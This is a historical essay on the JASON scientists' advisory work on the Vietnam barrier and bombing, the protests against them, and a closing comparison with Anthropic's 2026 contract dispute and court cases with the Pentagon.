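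The worst disorder came in September at Trieste, where physicists had gathered for Paul Dirac's seventieth birthday. About 300 people confronted Wigner, Wheeler, Townes, Weinberg and Elliott Montroll, all members or advisers of JASON, and called them war criminals. Wigner replied, "I am flattered by your accusations. They are compliments for me." When the organisers moved the meeting, protesters clashed violently with police. Much of the conference evidently still took place, since its proceedings were published as a book the following year, although Ienna and Turchetti write that it could not go ahead.

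### Complicity

Charles Schwartz, a Berkeley physicist, was the Jasons' most persistent American critic. He had worked at IDA in 1962, when, he recalled, everyone assumed that the United States was "the major force for good in the world". In 1972 he and other members of SESPA's Berkeley chapter interviewed every Jason they could find nearby, and they published their booklet in December. Its interviews need to be read with some care. Goldberger, Donald Glaser and Alvarez sent corrections, and the editors used a number of them. Watson and Townes said the summaries of their interviews misrepresented them and refused permission to print, but the editors printed the summaries anyway.

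In the booklet, Brown and colleagues mainly accused the Jasons of complicity. They argued that the Jasons had designed the automated battlefield, helped install it in Vietnam, and then urged the Pentagon to prepare it for use around the world. Garwin and Kendall had visited Vietnam in February 1968, during the siege of Khe Sanh. The Pentagon said the visiting scientists were helping to appraise new non-nuclear weapons.

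The evidence for the last part of the charge came from Major General John Deane, who ran Starbird's old organisation from 1970. In June 1971 a congressman asked him why a group that was supposed to close had acquired a worldwide mission instead. Deane answered that members of its scientific advisory committee had persuaded the Pentagon's research director to reconsider. He named six people, including Deitchman and three Jasons, Garwin, Lewis and Caldwell.

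Goldberger told interviewers that the barrier had been a serious attempt to end American involvement in a war he already thought "completely immoral". In a letter to another physicist, he blamed the military for using the barrier alongside the bombing instead of in place of it. This is a good defence of what the scientists did in 1966, but it does not cover the men Deane named, who by 1970 could see how the armed forces were using the sensors and still asked the Pentagon to keep developing them. They may have wanted the sensors for the defence of Europe, a use the Pentagon's research director had mentioned to the Senate, but that would have been unrelated to ending the bombing.

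The European critics focused on cluster bombs, and some of them had studied the weapons firsthand. In 1966 the philosopher Bertrand Russell set up an unofficial International War Crimes Tribunal, which sent investigators to Vietnam. Two physicists, Jean-Pierre Vigier and Marcello Cini, worked out how the bombs scattered their pellets, and Vigier reported that they could not break concrete or steel and were designed mainly to kill people. Bethe wrote to the Trieste protesters that JASON had never worked on plastic fragmentation bombs. Daniel Schiff, a young physicist from Orsay, asked in reply whether this was "really relevant" when the Jasons had recommended 10,000 of the steel kind.

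Schiff made the stronger case in that exchange, but he also compared the Jasons to chemists advising the Nazis on poison gas. The comparison ignored that the barrier's designers wanted to stop soldiers and trucks and hoped for less killing overall, whereas the gas chambers existed only for murder. When Schiff's colleagues prepared an open letter for American physicists, they moved a similar analogy to the end.

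Dyson called that letter "a more reasoned criticism" than others he had seen and thought it deserved a reasoned answer. He replied that he had only advised against using nuclear weapons and was proud of it. In a private letter in January 1973, he called the aims of the barrier study "illusory". His case also shows that some of the accusations were careless. The Orsay poster named 43 people as direct participants in "the American war of genocide" because they had been on a 1970 membership list. Dyson had not worked on the barrier, and Salpeter had to ask the collective to take his name off its publicity because he had left JASON.

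Drell dismissed the letter as a demand for "political and moral purification". He had argued inside the government for less bombing. In December 1967 he wrote to Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, urging a bombing halt in the far north of North Vietnam, partly to win back the trust of alienated students. But the problems he suggested for further study in the same letter included how technology could help missions into Cambodia and Laos, and whether larger search-and-destroy operations could change the war in the Mekong Delta. Hornig recommended him to Rostow as someone who did not let his worries "get in the way" of useful technology.

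The President's Science Advisory Committee gave the critics a stronger example than they knew. In the spring of 1968, a panel that included Goldberger and MacDonald reported that the bombing of North Vietnam had not stopped supplies and that expanding it would add little. The panel also made six technical recommendations, including faster work on laser-guided bombs and on a small air-dropped mine. General Wheeler welcomed the recommendations but rejected the reasoning and conclusions. Johnson said he did not regard bombing as "a matter of science". The panel had offered both better weapons and an argument for restraint, and the two men were free to accept only the first.

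### Secrecy and power

The protesters said that Gell-Mann had answered their questions in Paris with "I am not free to answer". Brown and colleagues called withholding knowledge from citizens in this way "arrogant and anti-democratic". Several Jasons had told them that each scientist must follow his own conscience in deciding whether to advise the government. The critics replied that a person's conscience needs other people's objections, and that secrecy kept others from objecting. They argued that a professor who used his academic standing to gain influence in Washington should also answer to other academics, and to the public whose lives his advice might affect.

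When SESPA members questioned Drell at Berkeley in October 1972, he said he did not feel obliged to tell them what he worked on and that they should look at the record. They answered that only about one per cent of it was public. Lewis, JASON's chairman, refused Schwartz's request to correct the membership list because one family had received anonymous telephone calls threatening the children's lives. Schwartz and his co-author Martin Brown wrote back that SESPA did not advocate threats, but that it was absurd to compare the calls with the killing of millions of people in Asia. Lewis had mentioned the calls only to explain why he would not supply more names, so their reply did not answer his point.

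Secrecy also made it harder for the Jasons to defend themselves. Dyson could tell readers in 1973 that he had advised against nuclear weapons, but they could not read the study for another thirty years. Goldberger could say that the barrier was meant to replace the bombing, but its design remained secret apart from the extracts in the Pentagon Papers. Critics had to take such claims on trust from men who had already decided what the public could know.

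Brown and colleagues also complained that the Jasons argued about means and never about ends. The scientists had opposed the bombing because it did not work, not because "it was better for Vietnamese to live than to die". This criticism is largely correct about the reports but wrong about some of the people who wrote them. Weinberg later admitted that the conclusions of the nuclear study were much what he had expected, and that he would not have helped to write it otherwise, for ethical reasons that the four men left out of the report. Moral conviction therefore influenced the advice, but he and his colleagues had presented it as neutral military analysis, which made it harder for outsiders to know what they stood for.

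The Jasons usually justified themselves by saying that the government needed critics inside as well as outside. Their best example was Garwin. In 1968 he and Bethe published an article in *Scientific American* against the Pentagon's planned anti-missile system, and he later helped force the White House to release a secret report critical of its supersonic airliner. Other Jasons pointed out that he had won a second term on the President's Science Advisory Committee even after the article. Brown and colleagues argued instead that officials put up with his occasional public dissent because his secret work was so valuable.

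Both explanations could be true. Garwin's inside knowledge gave his public criticism weight, and he gained some of that knowledge by working on the sensors. But an insider could criticize the anti-missile system much more easily than the war. Garwin could discuss the system's physics in public without revealing secrets, and Congress had to approve the funding. The barrier had neither advantage. Garwin seems to have said little in public about his part in it at the time, even though protesters called him a baby killer.

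Some Jasons stressed how little influence they had. When the interviewers asked Goldberger why JASON had not stopped missiles with multiple warheads, he called advising "a one percent effect". As the booklet pointed out, that is hard to reconcile with the claim that JASON was a valuable check on the Pentagon. Perhaps he meant that a small chance of preventing something terrible was worth the effort. Salpeter made a similar case in a letter to one of the European critics. He wrote that any scientist devoted to peace faced a dilemma in working with the military, but that the Jasons had done so in the hope of avoiding nuclear war.

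### A cheaper and longer war

The critics' most original argument was political. A conscript army is expensive, and voters see its dead come home. If machines find the targets and aircraft attack them, a President can withdraw the troops and continue the war. Brown and colleagues thought Nixon had done this. General Westmoreland had encouraged the idea in an October 1969 speech, predicting that technology would replace "wherever possible the man with the machine".

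Goldberger's own account of his hopes is uncomfortably close to what the critics feared. He told the interviewers that if the barrier worked, American ground troops might withdraw altogether or retreat to enclaves, and the fighting might shrink until it was "reported only on page 34 of the New York Times" and then peter out. He thought a forgotten war would be on its way to ending, while the critics feared that it could go on indefinitely because nobody was paying attention. They had good reason, given the secret air war in Laos.

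The argument is weaker about what the sensors did. Nixon was withdrawing troops because the public wanted them home, and he would have relied on bombers with or without Igloo White. Brown and colleagues wrote that simple tricks sometimes defeated the sensors, and that the system seemed less infallible after North Vietnam's 1972 offensive. Yet they concluded that science had been "essential in preventing, or at least in postponing" an American defeat. That may be true of aircraft, bombs and helicopters, but it is harder to support for the sensors.

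Ienna and Turchetti treat the quarrel as one between two ways of influencing a war: advice from above and public campaigning from below. Their example of public campaigning is the Russell tribunal, whose investigators published evidence about cluster bombs while the American government denied using them. Anyone could check the investigators' work. But the tribunal found the United States guilty of genocide, some scholars have criticised its verdicts as biased, and it did not stop the bombing. Ienna and Turchetti credit it with forcing American officials to respond and adding to European opposition to the war, though these effects are as hard to measure as the ones the Jasons claimed.

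### Who left and who stayed

Glaser expressed regret most plainly. He had worked on the 1966 study of the bombing, and he told his interviewers, "I now think it was a con job". He said the government had used the scientists' technical skills but had not listened to them. He had done nothing for JASON since, but remained a member to keep his security clearance in case he returned to government work. He still believed that the country needed good weapons and that "smart scientists make better weapons than dumb ones".

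Goldberger stopped taking a full part after the summer of 1967 but remained an adviser to the steering committee. He said that he and many others would probably go back to Washington if George McGovern, the antiwar Democrat, won the 1972 election. He found high-level government work "very seductive". James Bjorken, Richard Blankenbecler and Salpeter had left by 1972, but only Salpeter's reasons are clear. Kistiakowsky resigned from the barrier committee in January 1968, long before the protests reached the Jasons.

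Kendall seems to have learned the most from the experience. In 1969 he helped found the Union of Concerned Scientists, which grew out of protests at MIT against military research, and he spent much of the rest of his life campaigning publicly on nuclear weapons and nuclear power. After sharing the Nobel Prize in 1990, he wrote that his years advising the government from the inside had been valuable, but that it was often impossible to change an unwise policy that way, especially when the government was deeply committed to it.

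Drell, Dyson and Garwin stayed in JASON, and Garwin later led it. Gell-Mann joined the President's Science Advisory Committee. Bethe, who was trying to calm the dispute, noted that Drell had been willing to talk to the protesters and Gell-Mann had not. Physics Today's editor invited Drell, Dyson and Gell-Mann to answer the critics' letter, and Drell and Dyson replied.

### What the protests changed

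The protests had almost no effect on the barrier. The first sensors had been working for more than four years when students occupied Pupin Hall, and the air war over Laos ended in 1973 because of ceasefire agreements.

In 1973 JASON left IDA for SRI, a research institute in California, and it later moved to the MITRE Corporation, another non-profit organisation that works for the government. SRI had belonged to Stanford until 1970, when the university gave it up after protests against its military research. Students had separated both IDA and SRI from their universities, but both institutes had kept working for the Pentagon. The protests may have made JASON's move more attractive, but the move did not make the group more open. Members still chose their own successors, and most of their work was still secret.

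In the 1970s JASON broadened its subjects to include acid rain and the effect of carbon dioxide on the climate. Over the years biologists, chemists, oceanographers and computer scientists joined the physicists, and in 1983 the astronomer Claire Max became the first woman to join. Campus pressure gave the Jasons a reason to do more work they could talk about, but they had begun to move away from the war before that pressure reached them. In the spring of 1967 the steering committee had decided to "start over" with a list of topics that would be "important but not urgent". But they did not move very far. In 1970 IDA still got 90 per cent of its government income from the Defense Department. When Watson spoke at Berkeley in 1971 about JASON's review of laser research, he could discuss only the unclassified part. By his figures, 90 per cent of the government's spending on lasers was military.

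Schwartz's campaign had a more visible effect on the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional society. In 1967 Physics Today refused to print his letter against scientists' work on weapons, so he proposed amending the society's constitution to let members debate political questions. The members voted the amendment down, but the continuing argument led to the society's Forum on Physics and Society, where physicists could discuss such questions. Radical groups like SESPA soon had little opportunity to take part in it.

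The largest institutional loss was the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Nixon abolished in 1973. Bridger attributes this mainly to Nixon's anger at advisers who had publicly opposed his anti-missile system and the supersonic airliner. The war had already damaged relations between presidents and their science advisers, because presidents had come to value scientists who supplied technology without arguing about policy. Student protesters on the left and Nixon on the right both attacked the advisers, but there is little sign that he acted because of the protests. The men hurt most by the committee's abolition included some of the government's most effective critics of new weapons.

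Physicists also lost public esteem. In 1981 the American Physical Society asked nuclear physicists how attitudes to science had changed, and almost all said their prestige had suffered badly during the Vietnam years. It is impossible to say how much of this was due to JASON, which most Americans had never heard of.

### JASON since Vietnam

JASON remained independent enough to annoy its sponsors. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, wanted to add three members of its own choosing. The Jasons refused, and DARPA ended its support. After members of Congress and others objected, a more senior Pentagon office took over the contract. In 2009 JASON reported that the United States did not need a new generation of nuclear weapons. It later told the State Department that crickets had made the strange noises American diplomats recorded in Havana, which some people blamed on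 a microwave weapon.

In the spring of 2019 the Pentagon tried to end the arrangement again. Jim Cooper, a Democratic congressman who chaired the House subcommittee on strategic forces, revealed on 28 March that MITRE had received a letter ordering it to close JASON's contract by 30 April. Five days before the deadline, the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency offered the group an eight-month contract. Congress then intervened, and JASON returned to working under the Defense Department. It kept the contract after another competition in 2020.

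In 2024 the National Science Foundation published a JASON study on protecting research from foreign interference. It is unclear whether the group was still working in 2025 and 2026. About half of its studies are classified, so a shortage of new public reports would not mean it had closed.

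## Why did the scientists' influence fall short?

The scientists failed to stop the bombing of North Vietnam mainly because nobody with the power to halt it had agreed that a barrier would be a reason to do so. Participants and historians have suggested many other causes, most of them partly right, but these tend to explain other outcomes. The limits of the sensors explain why trucks kept getting through, and the Air Force's control of the aircraft explains why the sensors led to more strikes in Laos, but neither explains why Johnson kept bombing the North.

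Gordon MacDonald, who worked on both the barrier and the bombing studies, seems to have regarded the project largely as a success. During the war he was deputy to Maxwell Taylor, the retired general who ran IDA. In November 1984, at JASON's twenty-fifth anniversary celebration, he gave a talk called *JASON and the DCPG: Ten Lessons*, which Bridger summarises. MacDonald said a study gets results only if it has a customer with the authority and resources to act on it. McNamara had been that customer and gave the barrier his personal attention from the start. He also thought a group should know its subject and keep to what it does well. The California Jasons knew more about limited war than the Cambridge professors did, and the result was a largely technical study that stayed out of administration and left the engineers free to change the design.

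Bridger points out that these same supposed strengths had disillusioned Kistiakowsky. He and MacDonald were judging different results. MacDonald wanted to know how a study gets something built. His advice on that is sensible, though he forgot that the barrier report had recommended a task force under a single director. Kistiakowsky wanted the bombing to stop, which McNamara had no authority to order.

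### A single patron

The scientists had come to depend on McNamara partly by choice. In the spring of 1966 Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, suggested that the Pentagon arrange the Vietnam study so that it would "receive very high level attention" and officials could more easily carry out its findings. He knew his own office could do little. It relied on persuasion, often at regular lunches with McNamara and other officials, and Hornig had to push hard to get even part of a recommendation adopted.

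The scientists placed their hopes in McNamara a few months after his position had started to weaken, although they could hardly have known it. *McNamara in Crisis, 1966–1968* recounts that after the failed bombing pause he drifted away from Johnson, who began to overrule him.

McNamara's loss of influence explains much of what happened in 1967, when he was fighting the Joint Chiefs and the Senate at once. It explains less about the autumn of 1966, when he could still start a billion-dollar project over the services' objections and limit the number of attacks on the North. With more influence he might have won the argument, but he never used the influence he had to tell Johnson that the barrier should replace the bombing.

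McNamara's successor as Secretary of Defense, Clark Clifford, reacted in much the same way. In June 1968 he told Johnson that the science advisers' latest conclusions about the bombing were "probably valid", but he was more impressed by their technical recommendations and promised to use the report to make the attacks on supply routes more effective.

### The people who ran the system

John Alic, a former project director at the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, argued in a talk covered by ASU News' *'No help wanted'* that military insiders usually prevail over outside experts because few civilian appointees have comparable authority. If service leaders lose a dispute, they "expect to outwait their opponents". The barrier fits this pattern well, as McNamara overruled the services in September 1966 and left office seventeen months later.

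The services also kept the parts of the barrier they liked. Paul Dickson, whose history of the electronic battlefield Bridger quotes, wrote that the McNamara Line became the "Westmoreland Umbrella", a set of sensors and weapons that commanders could move around South Vietnam and neighbouring countries. By the summer of 1968 the Pentagon was ready to test eight combat uses for them. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes the irony that the Air Force, which had most opposed McNamara's idea, ended up with the only part of the barrier that survived.

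The organisers of the early summer studies might have foreseen this. Holbrow writes that they were used to being more than advisers, and knew from the Second World War that a weapon had to fit the training, maintenance and strategy of the organisation that would use it. Zacharias, one of those organisers, had been fairly successful with the Arctic radar line. A radar station gives warning of bombers whatever its commander thinks of nuclear strategy, but a commander could use signals from the sensors in Laos to justify fewer strikes or to order extra ones. The scientists' purpose therefore depended on what the Seventh Air Force intended, and it did not want to strike less.

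The services' control explains what happened over Laos, but not why the bombing of North Vietnam continued. Johnson himself decided to continue it. When he ordered a halt in 1968, the Air Force obeyed, although the Joint Chiefs had opposed one for years.

### What the scientists could have demanded

Many critics, including some Jasons, have thought that the scientists got nothing in exchange for their design. The order of events supports this view. McNamara already had the design, a general to build it and a deadline when Kistiakowsky told him that he would help only if the barrier was used to make the bombing unnecessary. Kistiakowsky could withhold only his own services and those of the colleagues he might recruit. In return for his help, he got a promise that McNamara would make an effort.

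McNamara also had reasons to want the equipment whether or not the bombing stopped. In September 1967 he told Johnson that "if effective at all, the components should be useful" elsewhere in Southeast Asia or the world. Because the parts were useful even if the bombing continued, the scientists had little bargaining power once they had handed over their design.

The scientists did have one other asset, their goodwill. In May 1967 Hornig complained to Johnson that the White House had invited too few scientists to a lunch for intellectuals. He warned that scientists were among the people most worried about Vietnam and hardest to deal with, and added that "we continue to need their support". In the summer of 1966, a united group of eminent physicists might have got something in return for its support.

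It is hard to say what the scientists could have demanded. McNamara could not bind Johnson, and no president would have promised to end a bombing campaign in exchange for an untested minefield. They could more realistically have asked for a fixed date to review the bombing against an agreed count of men and trucks. The barrier report had recommended counting the traffic before the mines went in, but it did not tie the count to any decision about the North.

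The Jasons were also divided. Weinberg later recalled that members took three views of the war. Some saw a military problem to which they could usefully contribute, some thought it was a nasty business that the United States could best end by winning, and some, like him, wanted nothing to do with it. Only a few would have thought of demanding a bombing halt in return for their help. This division seems to explain their failure to bargain better than simple naivety does, although Ann Finkbeiner, who interviewed many of them for her book *The Jasons*, concluded that they had been naive.

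### Secrecy

*The Advisor's Dilemma*, a chapter of the book *Advice and Dissent*, suggests that so few advisers appeal to the public because they adopt, rather uncritically, the "code of confidentiality and team spirit" of the officials around them. Scientists seldom discuss the ethics of advising before they begin, so they look to these officials when they suddenly face hard decisions under pressure. One argument they pick up is that an adviser owes an official the same confidence that a lawyer owes a client. Kistiakowsky's discreet resignation fits this description.

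The biologists who opposed herbicide spraying in Vietnam show what scientists could achieve in public. Most had no secrets to protect, and they argued in journals, in petitions and before Congress. According to Bridger, their early warnings about ecological damage and escalation did not stop the spraying. Later research linking dioxin, a contaminant in the herbicide Agent Orange, to birth defects had more effect, as did the Pentagon's own admission that defoliation was only moderately effective. The Air Force's spraying operation ended in 1971, after years of opposition. The military went on using other herbicides after it gave up Agent Orange, and the war continued.

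The Jasons would have found it harder to make a public case. They had no equivalent of birth defects, only the finding that the bombing did not work, and much of their evidence came from secret intelligence. McNamara himself gave Congress much the same finding in January 1967, but that summer Senator Stennis and his colleagues still demanded fewer restrictions on the bombing. In June 1971 newspapers printed the scientists' own words from the Pentagon Papers, but less than a year later Nixon resumed heavy bombing of the North.

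Secrecy protected the scientists from criticism that might have improved their judgement. Because of it, the public also heard about the mines and cluster bombs before it heard about the hope of ending the bombing. But the record gives little reason to think openness would have changed Johnson's policy in 1966 or 1967.

### The attraction of the technical problem

Victor Weisskopf, who helped build the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, remembered that his doubts faded as he became absorbed in the daily work. Some of his colleagues had secretly hoped the bomb would prove impossible to build. The scientists had feared that Germany would build one first, but when Germany surrendered, he recalled, "the thought of quitting did not even cross my mind". The men who designed the barrier belonged to the same profession, and several had been trained by veterans of that project.

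Some Jasons tried to solve a moral problem with technology. In August 1966, the month of the barrier report, Lederman and two other Jasons, Kenneth Case and Malvin Ruderman, proposed a weapon that would scatter tiny anaesthetic-tipped darts from a gun or a bomb. Anyone hit, soldier or villager, would fall unconscious for 4 to 20 hours. The three men wanted a more humane way of fighting. They knew that some victims would die because doses and people's sensitivity varied, but they reasoned that a small risk of death mattered less when the dart replaced a bullet. They also hoped that emphasizing humane methods would attract specialists who had found the subject repellent.

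The Jasons thought of themselves as candid outsiders, but Bridger notes that after weeks of briefings, they wrote in the barrier report about "deniability" in Laos and the geographical limits of the war much as McNamara's own staff did.

The scientists did consider politics. In a June 1967 memo, Richard Neustadt, the political scientist in the Cambridge group, set out a full political plan. The barrier would become the centre of the American effort and a symbol of its limited purpose. American forces could then shrink, an international police force could replace them, and Johnson could begin another term without the burden of the war.

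The scientists' plan had the same weakness as everyone else's in assuming that the barrier would work. They calculated how many rows of microphones a trail needed and how many cluster bombs would stop a convoy. Nobody seems to have examined as carefully what would lead Johnson to order a bombing halt, who would oppose him, or what he would do if the evidence was unclear. Those questions were at least as hard as the technical ones, and physicists had no special skill in answering them.

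### A barrier that could not do the job

Perhaps none of this mattered, because the barrier was never going to work. In 1991 Richard Garwin, one of the physicists who advised on building it, explained that sensors alone do not keep anybody out. Strikes on trucks were supposed to become so effective that the drivers would stop coming, just as a perfect minefield hurts nobody because nobody walks into it.

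The scientists' plan required Hanoi to give up, and their own report on the bombing had stressed how determined Hanoi was. The armed forces never gave the design a fair trial. The Air Force added extra steps before each strike, the mines decayed, and the siege of Khe Sanh cut short the test against men on foot. But by the early 1970s the Air Force had planted some 20,000 sensors and was bombing convoys that its pilots could not see, as the Jasons had wanted. It had more aircraft and better electronics than they had asked for, and the trucks still got through. Better management in 1967 would probably have made the trail more dangerous for a few months, until the North Vietnamese adapted.

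McNamara would not act on his promise because the barrier's prospects were poor. He had said that it must prove itself militarily first, and it never did. But even a successful barrier would not have been enough, since the Joint Chiefs would still have had a reason to keep bombing. Johnson then stopped bombing the North without a working barrier. The technical result mattered less to the decision to stop bombing than both the scientists and the generals had assumed.

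### How much any adviser could do

William McMillan, Westmoreland's scientific adviser, had advantages that Kistiakowsky lacked. He supported heavier bombing, lived in the same house as Westmoreland, and could tease him about his pet theories. In 1967 he took up the problem of the North Vietnamese guns that were shelling the men building the strong-point line. Scientists at Los Alamos designed and built several prototypes of a device that located guns by their sound, and McMillan spent a long time trying to get it into production. The Pentagon's research director refused to reimburse the laboratory. General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's successor, endorsed the device, but only a handful reached the field.

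So agreeing with the generals did not guarantee results. The barrier's engineers had far less trouble because McNamara had given them money and priority. One of them joked that if they had asked the Army for 10,000 chocolate cream pies by noon the next day, they would have got them. In both cases, the outcome depended on whether someone with a budget wanted the project.

The scientists had even less success with advice that called for no new equipment. John Baldeschwieler, a young Stanford chemist who advised the Army, recalled a briefing in Vietnam at which an officer showed him a graph of progress in winning control of the villages. The line rose steadily from the mid-1960s. Baldeschwieler asked when American troops had arrived in large numbers, then observed that, according to the graph, they had made no difference. The room was "utterly silent". He told the story to show how little sense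 such briefings made, and did not claim that his remark had changed anything.

Bridger's comparison of the war's scientific disputes suggests that experts influence policy more easily when a decision depends on whether something is technically feasible, as it did when officials asked whether a test ban could be enforced. The Jasons' first report on the bombing was careful common sense and contained hardly any science. Johnson was dismissive when he said that he did not regard bombing as "a matter of science", but he had a point, because a physicist had no more obvious authority than a general to judge the will of the North Vietnamese government.

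The Jasons' critics also overestimated their influence. The Berkeley booklet called the barrier an intervention "contributing decisively" to the prolonging of the war, which is hard to believe of a system that stopped so little. Still, without the scientists McNamara would probably not have ordered this system in September 1966, and he would have had weaker support for limiting the number of attacks on the North. The scientists had enough influence to get a large programme started, but they could not decide its purpose.

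### If the scientists had refused

An anonymous JASON member told *Science* in 1973 that the group had blown it. He said that when McNamara came to them in 1966, "we should have told him to shove it and made a public ...".

Dyson and Weinberg refused to work on the barrier. Dyson wrote in a 1979 memoir that he had thought hard about it because he generally preferred defensive weapons and believed it was morally better to defend a frontier than to batter a whole country. But he reasoned that if the war was wrong from the beginning, a defensive strategy would not make it right. He did not condemn his friends for deciding otherwise. Refusing this project did not stop the two men from giving other advice, and they then helped write the study against nuclear weapons.

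Even if all the Jasons had followed them, most of the hardware would probably have reached Vietnam. The Navy already had the listening buoys, and the services had the mines and cluster bombs or would have them soon. IDA had been producing papers on jungle warfare, such as *Human Smog as an Ambush Detector*. Some of the sensor research went back to a Pentagon programme for detecting nuclear tests. By 1967 an Air Force centre at Rome, New York, a limited-war group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida and an Army laboratory in Maryland were all working on detectors.

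There was no shortage of engineers either. In 1968 and 1969 a doctoral student, Jeffrey Schevitz, interviewed 34 weapons workers in California's Santa Clara valley. Nineteen opposed the war and had at least some moral qualms about their work, but most of the 34 either supported the war or did not feel strongly enough to give up their jobs. The sample was small, but it suggests that companies could have replaced any reluctant physicists with people who questioned the bombing less.

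McNamara would have found it harder to replace the Jasons as designers of a plan he could use. He wanted an alternative to more bombing, and before their study he had only Fisher's fence, which the Joint Chiefs said would require far too many soldiers. The Jasons showed him how to try a barrier with few troops. If they had refused, he might have dropped the idea, asked the services' laboratories and waited longer for an answer, or pressed on with a ground barrier. He built part of a ground barrier anyway, over the Marines' objections, and a longer one would have put more men within range of North Vietnamese guns.

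A sensor network would most likely have appeared a year or more later, with less money behind it. That would have reduced the main harm of the scientists' work by sparing Laos some strikes in 1968, though probably not many, since most of the increase that year came from aircraft that the bombing halt had freed. It would also have reduced the work's clearest benefit, because the Marines at Khe Sanh would have had to fight without the sensors that helped their gunners decide where to aim.

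Without the barrier, the United States might well have bombed the North somewhat more in late 1966 or 1967, but a completely different campaign is not very likely. The Joint Chiefs were asking for heavier bombing, and the barrier gave McNamara something to offer Johnson besides a refusal. If the scientists had turned down the whole summer study, McNamara would also have lost their assessment of Rolling Thunder. He would still have had the intelligence agencies' doubts and his own analysts' figures on lost aircraft, and Johnson would still have feared a war with China.

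A ground attack on the trail in Laos was less likely still. Westmoreland wanted one, but it would have needed many more troops and ended the pretence that Laos was neutral, and Johnson never allowed it. In February 1971 South Vietnamese troops crossed into Laos to cut the trail, with American air support but no American ground troops, whom Congress had barred from Laos. They withdrew in March after heavy losses. That invasion went ahead even though the sensors had been working for more than three years, so their absence would hardly have made Johnson invade in 1967.

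All of this assumes that the scientists would have refused quietly, as physicists usually did. Ten JASON members who had attended the 1967 summer session, including Drell, Dyson, Goldberger, Kendall and Weinberg, stayed away in 1968. JASON's steering committee wondered whether the cause was coincidence, competing meetings or poor pay, and a month later it voted to raise pay. Some of the ten may have been busy, but if their own committee did not see their absence as a protest, the Pentagon was not going to see it as one either.

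When Kistiakowsky resigned in 1968, *Science* treated the departure of one cautious man as a possible sign of massive disaffection among leading scientists, and as evidence that the Pentagon was finding it harder to recruit them. The public statement that the anonymous Jason wished for, with forty physicists refusing together in 1966, would have alarmed the White House far more, especially as Hornig was telling Johnson that he needed their support. It might have encouraged other insiders to speak earlier. It would also have ended the group's access to McNamara, and with it the secret reports in which the group told him the bombing was failing.

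The scientists were never close to leaving as a group. In the summer of 1966 the Jasons disagreed about the war, and those who disliked it believed they had found a Secretary of Defense who would listen. Even in January 1968, when nearly everyone on the barrier committee had lost faith in the policy, very few were ready to leave with Kistiakowsky.

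## How far does the case apply to AI developers that work with militaries?

Unlike the Jasons, an AI company that sells to the armed forces can write conditions into a contract and refuse to supply the next version of its product. But it may know far less than the Jasons did about how the armed forces use its work. Both points applied to Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, in 2026, when the Pentagon blacklisted it over two contract conditions and went on using Claude in a war against Iran.

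Hardly anyone has compared the Jasons with AI developers. A blog essay, *When Caution Becomes Treason* (2026), comes closest. It describes a seventy-year pattern, running from Oppenheimer through the Vietnam War to Anthropic, in which the Pentagon calls scientists with ethical concerns security risks, removes them and uses the technology anyway. That fits Oppenheimer better than the Jasons, whom the Pentagon kept paying. The atomic bomb is a more familiar comparison, but *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. The comparison between the Jasons and Anthropic therefore has to be inferred from the records of each case, and the record of Anthropic's is still incomplete.

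### The two conditions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Klare, *AI Goes to War*, 2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means using weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

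The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written for. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, told Pirate Wires that government rules and safety tests already imposed all kinds of restrictions.

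On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Amodei three days to accept. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he had "many other vendors" who had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might expose military systems to sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how he could justify both threats, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

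Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with the company.

In 1966 Kistiakowsky had only McNamara's private promise to try to use the barrier to end the bombing, and he took more than a year to conclude that the promise was worth little. Anthropic had its conditions in writing. They did not bind the Pentagon for long, but officials who wanted to use Claude more widely had to ask. The argument took place before anyone was known to have used Claude in the prohibited ways, and much of it was public.

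### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company in August. A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the appeals ruling, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) covers it in more detail.

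| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The law | Covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Covers manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| Anthropic's motives | Nothing suggested that it would sabotage its model | Irrelevant, because the law requires no bad motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism, which violated the First Amendment | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
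| Lack of advance notice | Violated the company's right to due process | Harmless, because the company had its say afterwards |
| Result | Struck down this designation and the wider bans | The other designation stands |

The Washington judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin relied heavily on what officials had written at the time, including Hegseth's complaint of "arrogance" and a memo by Michael that cited Anthropic's hostility in the press. These documents are strong evidence that the publicity mattered. But the dispute began with a contract term, and the Pentagon might well have dropped Anthropic over that alone. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

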